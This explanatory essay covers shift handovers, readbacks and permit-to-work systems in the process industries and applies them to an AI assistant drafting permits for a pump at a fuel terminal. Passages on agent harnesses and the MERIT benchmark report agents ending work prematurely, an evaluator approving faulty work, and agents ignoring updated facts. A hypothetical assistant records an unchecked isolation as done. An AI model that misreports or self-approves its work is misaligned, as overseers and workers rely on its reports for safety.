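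A better log might not have prevented the explosion. The tower's level gauge covered only the bottom nine feet, and the liquid had risen above that range in 15 of the last 19 start-ups, including this one. When the day operator restarted the flow, the gauge read 97%, which he thought normal. Later that morning, it showed the level falling while the tower was filling. Still, BP had no policy for effective communication between shifts and did not enforce formal handovers at Texas City. CSB notes that BP's refinery at Grangemouth, Scotland, where Adamson worked, had already studied its handovers and written a policy to improve them.

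Like "some raff", "P-101 isolated" leaves out details the reader needs. A fitter can't tell from it how secure the isolation is, or whether anyone still has to restore or remove part of the isolation.

### One pipeline out of three

In December of the same year, a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot north of London. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. A stuck gauge and a disabled safety switch allowed the overflow. The control room supervisors also appear to have been confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. The COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, a joint report by HSE and the Environment Agency, traces the confusion to poor handover procedures and overlapping windows on the screen that showed the tank levels.

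Three pipelines supplied the depot. The supervisors controlled the Finaline, while staff elsewhere controlled the two UKOP lines. The handover form covered only the Finaline, and supervisors recorded information about the other two informally, if at all. On the night of the accident, large batches of unleaded petrol were arriving through the Finaline and UKOP South. UKOP South was feeding the tank that overflowed, and shortly before the explosion the flow through that line rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge.

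So the form covered the pipeline that the supervisors operated but left out the two that could change without them doing anything. An AI assistant that wrote its handover notes from its own actions would leave a similar gap. Its notes would list the permits it had drafted and the work orders it had raised, but not the electricians' work on the breaker.

To avoid this, a site can choose the headings by working out what the next person needs to know to prevent an accident. Wilkinson and Lardner cite PRAWNS, a mnemonic used by air traffic controllers, as a product of such an analysis. It covers air pressure, the runway in use, neighbouring areas, weather, non-standard priority information and the strips that record each flight. The terminal's equivalent would include every pipeline and tank, no matter who controlled them.

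The Buncefield form also recorded only conditions at the end of the shift, not incidents during it. A fault cleared at midnight could be missing from the form at six. Similarly, a snapshot of P-101 at six would show that the motor had power, but not that somebody had removed an isolation at two. The assistant needs a record of the removal because permits and plans written before two may still depend on the isolation.

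Wilkinson, who took part in the official investigation, found that a mistaken understanding of the pipelines and tanks had persisted through some of the earlier shift changes. Several of the conditions on the higher-risk list were present. One supervisor had worked independently for only six weeks. On the Saturday before the explosion, a single supervisor covered two roles while working for the first time with a fairly new technician. Handovers usually took about ten minutes, and the supervisors were not paid for that time. Wilkinson and Lardner say that a handover on 12-hour shifts may typically need up to thirty minutes.

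The shift pattern could also preserve mistakes. On 12-hour shifts, the same two people often hand the plant back and forth. If the first gives a wrong account, the second may repeat it at the next handover, and it won't surprise the first because it matches what they said.

An agent's memory could also make one observation look like several, even with nobody else involved. Suppose the assistant reads its note "P-101 isolated" at the start of each session and copies it into a new summary at the end. After three sessions the claim appears in four places, and a reader could mistake these for independent confirmations when they all come from one look at the breaker. If the assistant copied the original observer and time along with the claim, the reader could see that the four entries share a source.

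### Descriptions that get shorter

According to a government statement in Hansard (1983), the official record of Parliament, Sellafield washed out its reprocessing plant during annual maintenance in 1983. Liquids more radioactive than normal went into a tank used for discharges to the sea. Staff tried to move the more active material to another tank but only partly succeeded, and a significant quantity of radioactivity reached the sea.

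HSE blames the discharge on poor communication between shifts, but there were other faults. The government statement refers to "a management error" in operating the plant. In Hansard (1984), an MP responding to two official reports said that both criticised the plant's management systems, and that the part of the plant handling sea discharges lacked warning systems.

The state of the tank would have been hard to describe briefly, because an accurate entry after the attempted transfer would have had to cover what had gone in, how much had come out, what might remain and whether it was safe to discharge. An entry such as "active liquid transferred" would have recorded the attempt as a success. Later readers might then have assumed that the tank held its usual contents.

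A description can also lose its qualifications as people summarize it. Suppose the first note on P-101 reads "Breaker locked off for motor change; power will go back on for a rotation test." A midnight summary shortens this to "P-101 isolated for motor change," and the six o'clock summary to "P-101 isolated." Each is a reasonable summary of the note before it, but someone who reads only the last one won't know that power is due to go back on for a test.

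AI agents often work from summaries like this because their software condenses the earlier parts of a long task to save space, a process called compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that choices about what to keep can be irreversible, and that it is hard to know in advance which details later steps will need. A summary made from an earlier summary can't restore anything the earlier one left out.

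Anthropic's design keeps a complete log of events outside the context window. The model can fetch part of the log, for instance to see what led up to a moment or to reread the details before acting. A summary does less damage if the original survives and the agent goes back to it. The agents that Engländer and colleagues tested usually ignored helpful documentation they had already seen, so it would be unwise to count on the assistant to reread the log unprompted. The terminal's software could instead fetch the original entries on P-101 whenever someone requests a permit for it.

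### A test of structured logs

Safety Solutions' *Handover tools and techniques for high-risk industries* describes a University of Southampton review of 83 papers on handover, two-thirds of which discussed standard protocols such as checklists or mnemonics. That proportion reflects researchers' interest in protocols rather than how well they work. Most of the case for structured logs in the process industries has come from accidents, interviews and observation. In *Effective Shift Handover*, Plocher, Yin and colleagues set out to test these logs experimentally at the Engen refinery in Durban, South Africa.

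Ten pairs of operators worked on a realistic simulator of a distillation unit. In each trial, one operator dealt with a power interruption or a burst steam line, shut the unit down and handed over to the other, who restarted it. The pair then swapped roles and did the other scenario.

In the first trial, operators used the refinery's existing electronic log, which had broad headings such as "Safety" and "Equipment". In the second, they used a log with specific sub-headings taken from a handover checklist. If a checklist topic did not apply, the operator had to acknowledge that there was nothing to report.

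The researchers scored each log against a model log by Engen's experts. Straight after the handover, they also tested what the incoming operator remembered, and during the restart they asked questions about the earlier shift.

| Measure | Checklist log | Existing log | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected items written in the log | 76% | 57% | below 0.02 |
| Items recalled after the handover | 51% | 42% | 0.12 |
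| Questions answered correctly during the shift | 56% | 49% | 0.11 |
| Average length of the handover | 324 seconds | 280 seconds | 0.13 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the type of log had no effect. Plocher and colleagues set a threshold of 0.10, more lenient than the common 0.05, and only the first difference met it on the reported values. The paper may slightly understate the evidence on recall and questions. It labels those p-values "one-tailed", meaning that they count only differences in the predicted direction, but the test statistics it prints imply one-tailed values of about 0.06, which would have met the threshold.

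The design of the experiment is a bigger problem than the p-values, because the checklist log always came second. Plocher and colleagues chose this order so that operators would not carry ideas from the checklist into the trial with the ordinary log, and they expected little benefit from practice because the operators did handovers all the time. But the operator who wrote the second log had been the incoming operator in the first trial, and had just faced the recall test and the questions. That experience could have taught them what a successor would need to know.

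The scenarios also favoured the checklist log, because the researchers included at least one event for every checklist category in each scenario. A problem on a real night might fit none of the categories. Blank fields for unusual events would help, and a handover checklist that Wilkinson and Lardner reproduce from research on a Mars rover mission includes a check that the form has them.

Plocher and colleagues think their results probably understate the benefit, because the operators had a median of about 20 years' experience and already knew what to pass on. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't include novices. A research consortium led by Honeywell, whose electronic log software the operators used, paid for the study.

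The result for the written log is the most relevant one for an AI assistant, because a new session may have only the text, while a person can make up for a thin log by asking questions or remembering yesterday's shift. If the headings account for even part of the gain from 57% to 76%, they are an improvement that takes little effort. The spoken handover took 44 seconds longer on average, and one participant said that filling in the log was the slower part, although operators did most of that during the shift.

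### Handover files for AI agents

Software developers have built something similar for agents that work on one project over many sessions. In November 2025, Anthropic published a design for a harness, the program that runs such an agent and supplies its tools and text. In this design, the first session sets up the project without writing any of the product. It creates a list of required features, a progress file, a history of code changes and a script that starts the software.

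Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* reports that the list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features, all initially marked as failing so that the agent would not decide too early that it had finished. A summary by another developer, also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, adds that models were less likely to accidentally damage the list when it was in JSON, a strict data format, than when it was in ordinary formatted text.

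In each later session, the agent starts by reading the progress notes and running the start-up script, and ends by saving its code and updating the notes. A course page by the training company JR Academy recommends quickly testing the software at the start of every session, because new code can otherwise hide an existing fault.

These steps closely match HSE's three stages. Updating the notes is preparation, reading them is the exchange, and the opening test is the cross-check. But the exchange is one-way, because the session that wrote the notes has ended and can't answer questions.

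The terminal could borrow the idea of marking everything as failing at first. Every isolation point on a draft permit would start as "not confirmed" and change only when somebody recorded a check. That would have prevented the assistant from recording the isolation of P-101 as done when it had only read the plan.

Anthropic's guidance on long-running tasks suggests that a progress file should track the current status, the completed tasks, and the approaches that failed and why. Without a record of the failures, a new session may repeat them. Research on aircraft maintenance that Wilkinson and Lardner cite similarly found that handovers between people work best when they include problems, possible solutions and intentions as well as finished work. On P-101, the next crew would learn much more from the note "could not refit lock, hasp broken" than from the absence of a lock.

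In March 2026 Anthropic described two ways to continue a task after the context window fills up. Compaction shortens the conversation and lets the same agent carry on. A context reset clears the window and starts a new agent, which receives a structured handover with the state of the work and the next steps. The new agent gets a clean start, but its context lacks anything the handover left out.

Anthropic had adopted resets because its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work too early when it detected that its context window was nearly full, and compaction alone did not fix this. The next model it used, Claude Opus 4.5, mostly did not do this, so Anthropic dropped the resets and relied on compaction. *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the old resets "dead weight".

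This history doesn't show which method keeps facts more current, because Anthropic was solving a different problem. A plant may have a separate reason to prefer resets, or at least to require a written handover at each shift change. An operator can read and correct a handover file before the next session starts, whereas automatic compaction may happen mid-task without anyone checking the result.

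The March design also separated the agent that did the work from the one that judged it, because agents tended to praise their own work. Anthropic compared the two approaches by having a single agent and a team of agents each build a program for making video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but the game in it did not respond to the controls. The team had a planner and a separate evaluator, which clicked through the running program as a user would. Its game was playable, but the run cost more than 20 times as much.

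This was one comparison, and the planner may account for part of the difference. The evaluator also needed a lot of adjustment. In early runs it found real faults and then reasoned its way to approving the work anyway. So when an agent marks its own task "done" in a handover file, that is weak evidence that the task is finished, and the reader needs to know who checked the result and how.

Mistakes made while learning this are also easier to undo in software. An agent can test a web page in seconds and restore yesterday's code if the test fails. Testing P-101 means getting everyone clear of the pump, and a fitter's injury can't be reversed like a code change.

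### A record for pump P-101

Suppose the terminal had used a structured record that night. The electrician enters the breaker's state at ten past two, and the night operator adds the remaining work before the handover at six. The entry for the motor's power supply might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Value | P-101 motor supply: ON. Breaker closed, no locks fitted. Replaces "isolated", 22:00. | A vague or outdated word standing for the actual condition |
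| Time observed | 02:10. Handover summary written 06:00. | An old observation taking on the date of a newer summary |
| How observed | Motor turned during rotation test; electrician then looked at the breaker. | A plan or an assumption passing for a check |
| By whom | A. Khan, night electrician, with phone number | A question going to somebody who was not there |
| Dependencies | Seal change requires this supply to be locked off. | A permit that still relies on the earlier isolation |
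| Expiry | At the next work on the breaker, or 10:00 at the latest. Then "unknown". | Indefinite reliance on one observation |
| Unfinished work | Isolation not restored after test. Seal change not started. Motor heater circuit not checked. | The next crew mistaking a pause for the end of the job |
| Safety systems overridden | Nothing to report. Override list read at 05:50. | A blank that could mean either "none" or "nobody looked" |

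With this record in its context window, the assistant would have a specific reason not to write "P-101: isolated" at seven. It could instead list what the fitter needs before starting: a locked breaker, a check of the heater's separate circuit, and confirmation that the valves on either side of the pump are shut and holding. The heater and the valves each need their own entry because the electrician could not check them by looking at the breaker.

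When an entry expires, the software should mark it "unknown" and keep it in the record. If it deleted the 02:10 entry at 10:00, a search might return the 22:00 note as the most recent one, and the pump would appear to be isolated again. Any work on the breaker should also end the entry's validity at once, because somebody could lock the breaker off at 07:30, before the entry expires.

Filling in eight fields for every valve and breaker on the site would be too much. Wilkinson and Lardner warn that unnecessary information devalues a handover system. The terminal could keep full entries only for equipment that is in an abnormal state, that changed during the shift or that the next shift plans to work on. Its software could fill in the time of each entry and the name of whoever was logged in. Someone who was there would still have to record how each observation was made and what work was left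 unfinished.

Compulsory fields can also encourage people to fill them in without checking. At Texas City, a supervisor initialled the start-up procedure to show that the alarm checks were complete, although the technicians had not tested most of the alarms. A trainee signed off many other steps on a trainer's orders without knowing whether anyone had done them. A language model completing a form could also write "nothing to report" just because the field requires an answer. The last entry in the table therefore names the list that somebody read and the time they read it. If the assistant cannot cite both, it should write "not checked".

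## Checking that an update was received and will be used

The record for P-101 prevents an accident only if somebody reads it and changes a plan because of it. The Energy Institute's *Human factors briefing note no. 10* (2011) recommends giving the sender feedback that shows the message has arrived and the receiver understands it. A reply can show that a message arrived without showing that anyone understood it, and someone who understands it may still do nothing. Acknowledgement has four levels: delivered, repeated back, understood and acted on.

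### One message at four levels

Suppose that at 02:10 the electrician messages the night operator: "P-101 motor supply on, breaker closed, no locks fitted." The operator is on the phone about tank 12 and taps "OK" to clear the message from the screen. The message has reached the operator, but the tap doesn't show that the operator read which pump it was about.

The operator might instead radio back "P-101 supply on, breaker closed, no locks," which repeats the message correctly. But if the operator assumes that the electrician will lock the breaker again before leaving, the operator has misunderstood how long the power will stay on.

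The operator may instead understand that the pump will stay live, and why that is dangerous, but still hand over the morning pile at six with the draft permit for the seal change in it. To act on the update, the operator has to withdraw or correct the draft.

An AI assistant can fail at the same points. It can have the message in its context window and not reply, or copy the message into a reply without connecting it to the seal change. It can also correctly answer a question about P-101 and still write "P-101: isolated" on the permit.

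### How readback works

In a readback, the receiver restates a message so that the sender can correct it. Pilots and air traffic controllers do this all day by radio. SKYbrary's *Read-back or Hear-back* (2024) gives the international definition, which lets the receiver repeat either the whole message or the appropriate part. An exchange runs like this:

1. The controller addresses an aircraft by its call sign and gives an instruction, such as a new altitude.
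2. The pilot repeats the important parts, with the call sign.
3. The controller compares the pilot's words with the instruction.
4. If they differ, the controller corrects the pilot, who reads back again.
5. The controller watches the aircraft to check that it complies.

The third step is the sender's job. *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition* (Chen, Kopald and colleagues, 2017) explains that American controllers must make sure the pilot's readback is correct. If a controller misses a mistake, the pilot may take the silence as confirmation.

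*Pilot-Controller Communication Errors* (Cardosi, Falzarano and Han, 1998) examined 386 incident reports that American pilots and controllers had filed voluntarily, containing 407 communication errors. In 47% of the errors, the pilot read back the instruction wrongly and the controller did not correct it. In another 25%, the pilot did not read the instruction back. These percentages don't show how common each error is in normal flying, because people rarely report a mistake that somebody corrected at once.

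One of the reports shows why a bare acknowledgement is weak evidence that a message was understood. A first officer asked to fly direct to a navigation point. The controller answered "unable", but the other pilot heard "when able". The first officer replied with only the flight number, which would have fit either answer.

A partial readback can mislead too. A controller told a pilot to turn to a heading of 270 degrees, and the pilot replied "OK, leaving 310 for 270". The controller thought both numbers were headings, but the pilot had taken 270 as an altitude and was descending from 31,000 feet to 27,000. The plane came closer to another aircraft than the rules allow. "P-101 on" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could mean that the pump is running or only that its motor has power.

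A further 18% of the errors were what Cardosi and colleagues call "hearback type II". The controller gave the wrong instruction, the pilot repeated it correctly, and the controller didn't notice the mistake. At the terminal, the electrician might type "P-102" after working on P-101. The assistant would read back "P-102", and only the electrician could tell that the message was wrong. The electrician therefore needs to compare the readback with the label on the breaker, because the message contains the same typing error.

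### How often readbacks go wrong

Three studies counted errors in recordings of ordinary radio traffic between controllers and pilots. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) used tapes from centres that handle aircraft between airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) used recordings from one such centre. *The Outcome of ATC Message Complexity on Pilot Readback Performance* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2006) used recordings from five of the busiest facilities that guide aircraft into and out of airports.

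| Study | Recordings | Messages with a readback error | Errors the controller did not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi | 47 hours, eight centres | 27 of 3,576 (0.8%) | 3 of 27 (11%) |
| Lennertz and colleagues | 10 hours, one centre, 2016 | 9 of 1,169 (0.8%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Prinzo and colleagues | 50 hours, five approach facilities, 2003–04 | 688 of 11,159 (6%) | 665 of 723 (92%) |

(Some of the 688 faulty readbacks contained more than one error, which is why the last column counts 723.)

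Much of the difference arises because Prinzo and colleagues counted readbacks that left out a word or a digit as errors. These omissions made up 461 of the 723 errors, and controllers corrected only eight of them, perhaps because the meaning was clear anyway. Under a more lenient count, the error rate fell from 6% to 1.3%.

But in 128 of the errors, the pilot substituted a wrong number rather than leaving something out, and controllers corrected only 38 of those. The recordings came from periods of heavy traffic, when controllers have less attention to spare. In earlier tape studies that Cardosi and colleagues summarise, controllers corrected 89% of readback errors when directing aircraft between airports but only 50% when directing them on the ground. A terminal can't assume that the sender will catch a wrong readback, particularly on a busy night.

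People are less likely to notice an error in a readback when they expect it to be correct. Cardosi and colleagues point out that more than 99% of the readbacks controllers hear are correct, so controllers tend to hear a correct one even when the pilot has made a mistake. An electrician who has received fifty accurate readbacks from the assistant may well approve the next one without reading it.

Long messages also need repeating or correcting more often. In Cardosi's tapes, the controller had to do this after 8% of instructions with five or more pieces of information, compared with 1–3% of shorter ones. In one exchange, the pilot got both the air pressure setting and the speed wrong. The controller corrected the pressure, which came last, but missed that the pilot had said 300 knots instead of 200.

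*The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) recommends that controllers include at most three topics in a message and repeat the names of places, spelling them out if necessary. The electrician could follow this advice by reporting the breaker in one message and the broken lock hasp in another, and by writing "P-101, the seal pump" in full.

Very few readback errors lead to serious trouble. Chen and colleagues estimate that airport towers have about one runway incursion (an aircraft on a runway without permission) for every 407,000 readback errors. The estimate is rough because it assumes one error per hour on every tower frequency. The rate is probably so low partly because controllers keep watching the aircraft after the readback and can see if one goes the wrong way, whereas nobody at the terminal watches P-101's breaker after the electrician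 leaves.

Chen and colleagues propose software that listens to the pilot and the controller and alerts the controller when what they say doesn't match. The hard part is deciding which differences matter. In exchanges from John F. Kennedy airport in New York, pilots often changed the order of an instruction or left part of it out, and controllers accepted this. Typed messages at the terminal would be easier to check, because software could compare the equipment number and the breaker's state and ignore the rest of the wording.

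### A summary by the receiver

Some hospitals use I-PASS, a method for handing over patients between shifts that requires more than a readback. The name is a mnemonic for its five steps. The outgoing doctor says how ill the patient is, sums up the case, lists what needs doing, and explains what might go wrong and how to respond. In the last step, "synthesis by receiver", the incoming doctor summarises the handover. This is harder than repeating a sentence because the doctor has to pick out what matters.

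*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer and colleagues, 2014) tested I-PASS with doctors in training at nine hospitals. MDedge's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors* adds that these were paediatric programmes in the United States and Canada, with 36 to 182 trainees each. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23% after the hospitals adopted I-PASS, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events (harm to patients that better care could have avoided) fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100.

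These are large improvements in outcomes that matter, so the study is stronger evidence than one that only scores handover quality. But it compared the same hospitals before and after the change, with no control group over the same period, so something else that changed there could account for part of the improvement.

We also can't tell how much of the reduction in errors came from the receiver's summary, because the hospitals introduced it together with the rest of the mnemonic, communication training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep the new habits going. A terminal manager therefore shouldn't expect 23% fewer errors just from having an operator, or an AI assistant, summarise each handover. Researchers could measure the summary's effect by assigning some wards to the full programme and others to the same programme without the summary.

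Later studies give better evidence that doctors keep using the method than that it reduces harm. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 electronic handovers. Eighteen months after the intervention, eight of nine measures of quality had improved, but there was no statistically significant change in hospital readmissions or reported complications. That doesn't contradict the 2014 result, because readmissions depend on much besides handovers. *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a teaching hospital in Sudan, reports improvements in every element of the method, including the receiver's summary. It was another before-and-after comparison of the whole package, so it can't isolate the summary's effect either.

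### Agents that have the right fact and don't use it

A language model can easily repeat a message that it may not go on to use. A pilot who reads back an altitude must have heard it and remembered it for a few seconds, but an assistant can copy the electrician's message word for word from its context window. This shows that the text arrived, but not that it will affect the permit.

Written messages also remove most of the mishearing that readback is good at catching. Lennertz and colleagues make this point about the text messages that American air traffic control was preparing to introduce. Such messages can't produce readback errors, but a controller can still send the wrong instruction, and a pilot can still misread a correct one.

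Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, measured how often agents that had the right fact used it. Their benchmark, MERIT, gives agents tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. In the tests of updated facts, one session establishes a fact, such as the size of a refund, and a later session changes it. In a final session, the agent must carry out the task without being told the fact. Before each test, software checked that the fact did not appear in the final session's instructions or in the data available through the agent's tools, so the agent could find it only in its memory. In the main tests, agents without memory never succeeded.

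Mishra and Mishra checked retrieval and use separately. They first checked whether the text that the memory search had placed in the context window contained the latest value. They then looked for that value in the commands the agent sent to its tools. An agent that retrieved the updated refund amount of $40 but issued a refund of $60 would pass the first check and fail the second.

With GPT-4.1 mini and a search based on similarity of meaning, the retrieved text contained the latest value in 55 final sessions. The agent acted on that value in 30 of them and didn't use it in the other 25 (45%).

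The true figure may be somewhat lower, because the software could miss a value that the agent had written in a different format. A person reviewed 100 sessions from the benchmark without seeing the software's results, and reached the same result in 93. In the other seven, the person thought the agent had used the value and the software had missed it.

The 45% also mixes failures that would have very different consequences at a plant. The search often returned the old and new values together, and the agents sometimes chose the old one, averaged the two or asked which was right. If an assistant asked the night operator whether P-101 was still isolated, MERIT's method would count the question as ignoring the update, although asking might prevent an accident.

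Newer models may do better, but the problem remains. With the same kind of search, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 75% of the customer support tasks that depended on an updated fact. It completed all of them when the memory replaced old values instead of keeping both old and new.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed only 75% of these tasks even with the full history of earlier sessions. It quoted the revised refund but declined to pay it and asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because the only evidence of approval was its own earlier messages. Mishra and Mishra call this arguably correct, though they saw it in a single small test.

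That sort of caution would be useful at the terminal if the assistant applied it to both records. If it can't confirm who sent the 02:10 message about P-101, it has reason to doubt that the power is on, but that doubt doesn't make the 22:00 note reliable again. The assistant should record the supply as "unknown" and ask somebody to check the breaker.

### Questions that depend on the update

A better check is to request something the assistant can't copy from the message. One option is a consequence question, whose answer depends on whether the update is true. The night operator could ask, "Can the fitter open P-101's casing at seven without anyone touching the breaker?" The answer is yes if the motor is still isolated and no if it has power. The question shouldn't mention that the power is on, because the assistant could then answer from the question alone.

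An assistant that answers every question about opening equipment with "no, check the isolation first" would also pass, whether or not it had taken in the message. The operator can guard against this by also asking "Can the electrician repeat the rotation test without restoring the supply first?", because the update makes the correct answer yes. An assistant that relied on the old note would get both questions wrong, and one that always said no would get the second wrong.

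The operator could also ask which planned jobs the message changes. The right answer would include the seal change on P-101 but not an inspection of P-102. A list of every job on the site would be almost as unhelpful as an empty one, so the operator has to check for wrongly included jobs as well as missing ones. The assistant needs to know which jobs depend on the breaker, and the "Dependencies" field in the handover record lists them.

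Both kinds of question draw attention to P-101, which makes the test easier than the real task. For the same reason, STALE's direct questions were easier than requests worded as if the old fact were still true. To avoid hinting at which job to reconsider, the terminal's software can save the assistant's morning plan before the message arrives, have the assistant write the plan again afterwards, and mark what has changed.

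A language model may word the same plan differently each time, so the software should compare specific entries, such as the state of each power supply and the checks required before work. It can also have the assistant write the plan twice without the new message to measure how much the entries vary by chance. An unchanged plan may be correct, because some updates don't affect any planned work, so somebody has to decide beforehand what should change. That is practical for isolations but would take too long for every line in the log.

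### A worked exchange

At 02:10 the electrician, A. Khan, reports that P-101's supply is on, with the breaker closed and no locks fitted. The assistant replies that it has replaced the 22:00 entry "isolated" with this state. Khan, still standing at the breaker, checks the reply against the label and confirms it.

At 02:15 the night operator asks which morning jobs are affected. The assistant answers that the seal change can't start until somebody has locked the breaker off and tested the isolation, and that the work on P-102 can go ahead. The software compares the old and new plans and gets the same result. The seal job now includes locking the breaker off, and the P-102 job hasn't changed.

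At seven the fitter asks for a permit to open the pump, assuming it is isolated. The assistant writes on the permit, "P-101 motor supply on; lock off and test before opening." This is the first evidence that the update has changed the permit the fitter will use.

The exchange could go wrong in several ways.

| What goes wrong | What the checks show | How the site could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Khan types "P-102" by mistake. | The assistant repeats the wrong message perfectly, and its later answers agree with it. | Khan compares the readback with the label on the breaker. |
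| The assistant repeats "P-101" but files the message under P-102. | The readback is correct, but the assistant leaves the seal change out of its list of affected jobs. | The operator asks which jobs the message changes. |
| The assistant gives the same cautious answer to everything. | It correctly says that the fitter can't open the pump yet. | The operator adds a question to which the right answer is yes. |
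| The assistant answers correctly at 02:15 but writes "isolated" on the permit at seven. | The readback, the answers and the revised plan are all correct. | The software compares the finished permit with the latest record before the fitter receives it. |

In the last case, no question the operator asks at 02:15 would reveal the problem. The permit request may start a new session, in which the memory search returns the 22:00 note and misses the later message. Even if the search finds both, the fitter's wording makes the assistant more likely to use the old one. Asking the consequence question again just before the assistant writes the permit would put the right answer into its context window, but agents in MERIT often had the right value in context and didn't use it.

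The software therefore has to check the permit as well as the answers, much as Mishra and Mishra examined the agents' commands. Looking for the new value may not be enough, because an assistant can leave out the line about the motor supply. The permit would then contain no false statement about P-101, but it wouldn't warn the fitter. The software should require the line, compare it with the latest entry for that breaker and hold the permit if the two differ.

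## Permits: allowing work only while the plant is in a stated condition

A permit that matches the latest record can still be wrong by the time the fitter opens the pump. Permit systems deal with this by splitting a job into steps, requiring a signed statement from a named person at each step, and limiting how long anyone may rely on those statements.

### The life of a permit

HSE's *Guidance on permit-to-work systems* (HSG250, 2005) describes what each signature on a permit should confirm. For the seal change on P-101, the steps are as follows.

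| Step | Statement | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The seal on P-101 needs changing. The work covers the casing and seal only. | Maintenance planner |
| Hazard assessment | The motor could start, and the casing could hold petrol under pressure. The listed precautions would control both. | Shift supervisor, with people who know the pump |
| Isolation | The breaker is locked off. The valves on both sides are shut and holding, and the casing is empty. | The electrician and the operator who did each part |
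| Issue | The isolations are in place, and the permit is valid until 15:00. | Shift supervisor |
| Acceptance | The fitter understands the job, the hazards and the precautions, and has explained them to anyone helping. | Fitter |
| Display | P-101 is under maintenance and must not run. | Control room operator |
| Suspension | Work has stopped with the casing open. The isolations remain. | Fitter and shift supervisor |
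| Revalidation | The plant is still safe to work on, and the new crew knows the hazards. | Incoming supervisor and fitter |
| Handback | The new seal is in and the pump is ready for testing. | Fitter, then shift supervisor |
| Cancellation | The pump has passed its test and is back in service. | Shift supervisor |

Only some of the people who sign a permit need to have looked at the equipment. The electrician who locks off the breaker has seen it, but the supervisor who issues the permit may be relying on the electrician's signature. The fitter signs at acceptance to confirm their own understanding. A permit can therefore have five signatures when only one person has looked at the breaker.

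If the job runs into the next shift, somebody has to check the plant again before writing a new expiry time. Otherwise the new time would only make an old observation look recent. These checks take time, and HSE warns that permits can pile up at the start of a shift. It advises sites to spread the work out or provide more authorisers at busy times. An AI assistant that drafted twenty permits for the start of a shift could make the queue worse, because people would still have to inspect the equipment for each one.

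HSE wants copies of the permit at the job, in the control room and with whoever issued it. An operator who wants to start P-101 should come across the permit even if they don't know it exists.

That matters most when a permit is suspended, because there may be nobody at the pump to warn the operator. Suppose the fitter opens the casing, finds that the new seal is the wrong size and goes home. Whoever suspends the permit needs to write on it that the casing is open. An operator who reads only "seal change suspended" might assume that the fitter never started and that the pump is fit to run.

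### Piper Alpha: one pump under two permits

Operators on Occidental's Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea probably made a mistake of this kind on 6 July 1988. Explosions and fire destroyed the platform, killing 165 of the 226 people on board and two rescuers. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, which published its report in November 1990.

The platform produced condensate, a light liquid consisting mainly of propane. One of two pumps, A or B, injected it into the oil export line while the other stood by. Each pump had a relief valve to let out excess pressure. According to *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018), the valves were on the floor above, about 8 metres higher than the pumps and 15 metres away.

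On the morning of 6 July, staff took out a permit for maintenance on pump A, which had a vibrating coupling. Because the pump was out of service, they also took out a separate permit and removed its relief valve for recertification. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a condensed version of Cullen's account, reports that neither permit mentioned the other.

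The crew removed the valve early in the afternoon and recertified it, but ran out of time to put it back. Their supervisor suspended the permit until the next day and returned it to the control room without telling the operations staff how far the job had got. At the shift handover, the crews discussed the work on the pump but not the missing valve. No one had recorded its removal in the control room log or the maintenance log.

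The filing system made the second permit hard to find. Sylvester-Evans (1990), in *"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy*, explains that the control room normally kept active permits in pigeonholes arranged by location. The pump and its relief valve were on different levels, so their permits belonged in different pigeonholes even while both jobs were active. Suspended permits went to the safety office, which filed them by contractor. Macleod and Richardson say the office filed them by trade. Either way, an operator looking for work that affected pump A would have needed to know who was doing it, and nobody had mentioned the job.

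Pump B tripped at about 21:45, and the operators could not restart it. They needed a pump to keep production going. They knew that pump A was out for maintenance, but Macleod and Richardson say that this maintenance had not begun and that the fault was not especially serious, so it was reasonable to consider using the pump. (The Center for Chemical Process Safety describes the restart as coming after maintenance, which makes the decision harder to understand.)

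A production supervisor collected pump A's permit from the control room and signed it off, and a maintenance supervisor signed it a little later. Both could have been right about the state of the pump, because the other permit covered the missing valve. To return the pump to service, the operators had to restore its electrical power, reconnect the air supply to its valves and open them from a panel beside it. The isolation valves had no locks, and nobody had blocked the pipe with a spade (a solid plate).

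The first explosion, at about 22:00, broke the firewalls on either side of the gas compression module, wrecked the control room and started an oil fire. Twenty minutes later, the heat ruptured the first of several high-pressure gas pipelines from other platforms. Smoke and flames kept people from reaching the fire pumps, which were on manual control to protect divers. Better permits might have prevented the first leak, but the scale of the disaster had several other causes.

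### What the inquiry established and what it inferred

Much of the equipment sank, and Sylvester-Evans notes that no direct witness of the gas cloud or the explosion inside the module survived. The inquiry therefore had much better evidence of what people did with the permits than of what happened in the pipework.

The recovered accommodation block contained a copy of the relief valve's permit. Witnesses described how pump B tripped and how pump A's permit was signed off, and the control room operator described the alarms that followed. The inquiry also heard enough about ordinary practice to judge the permit system as a whole. Cullen found that the procedure was inadequate, that staff did not follow it and lacked adequate training, and that no one monitored it.

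The inquiry had to infer that the operators got as far as letting condensate into pump A, and that the crew had covered the open pipe with a blind flange, a metal cover bolted over the end, without fully tightening it. In Cullen's most likely explanation, as little as 30 kilograms of condensate escaped there in about thirty seconds. The inquiry also spent a lot of time inferring what the night shift knew about the missing valve.

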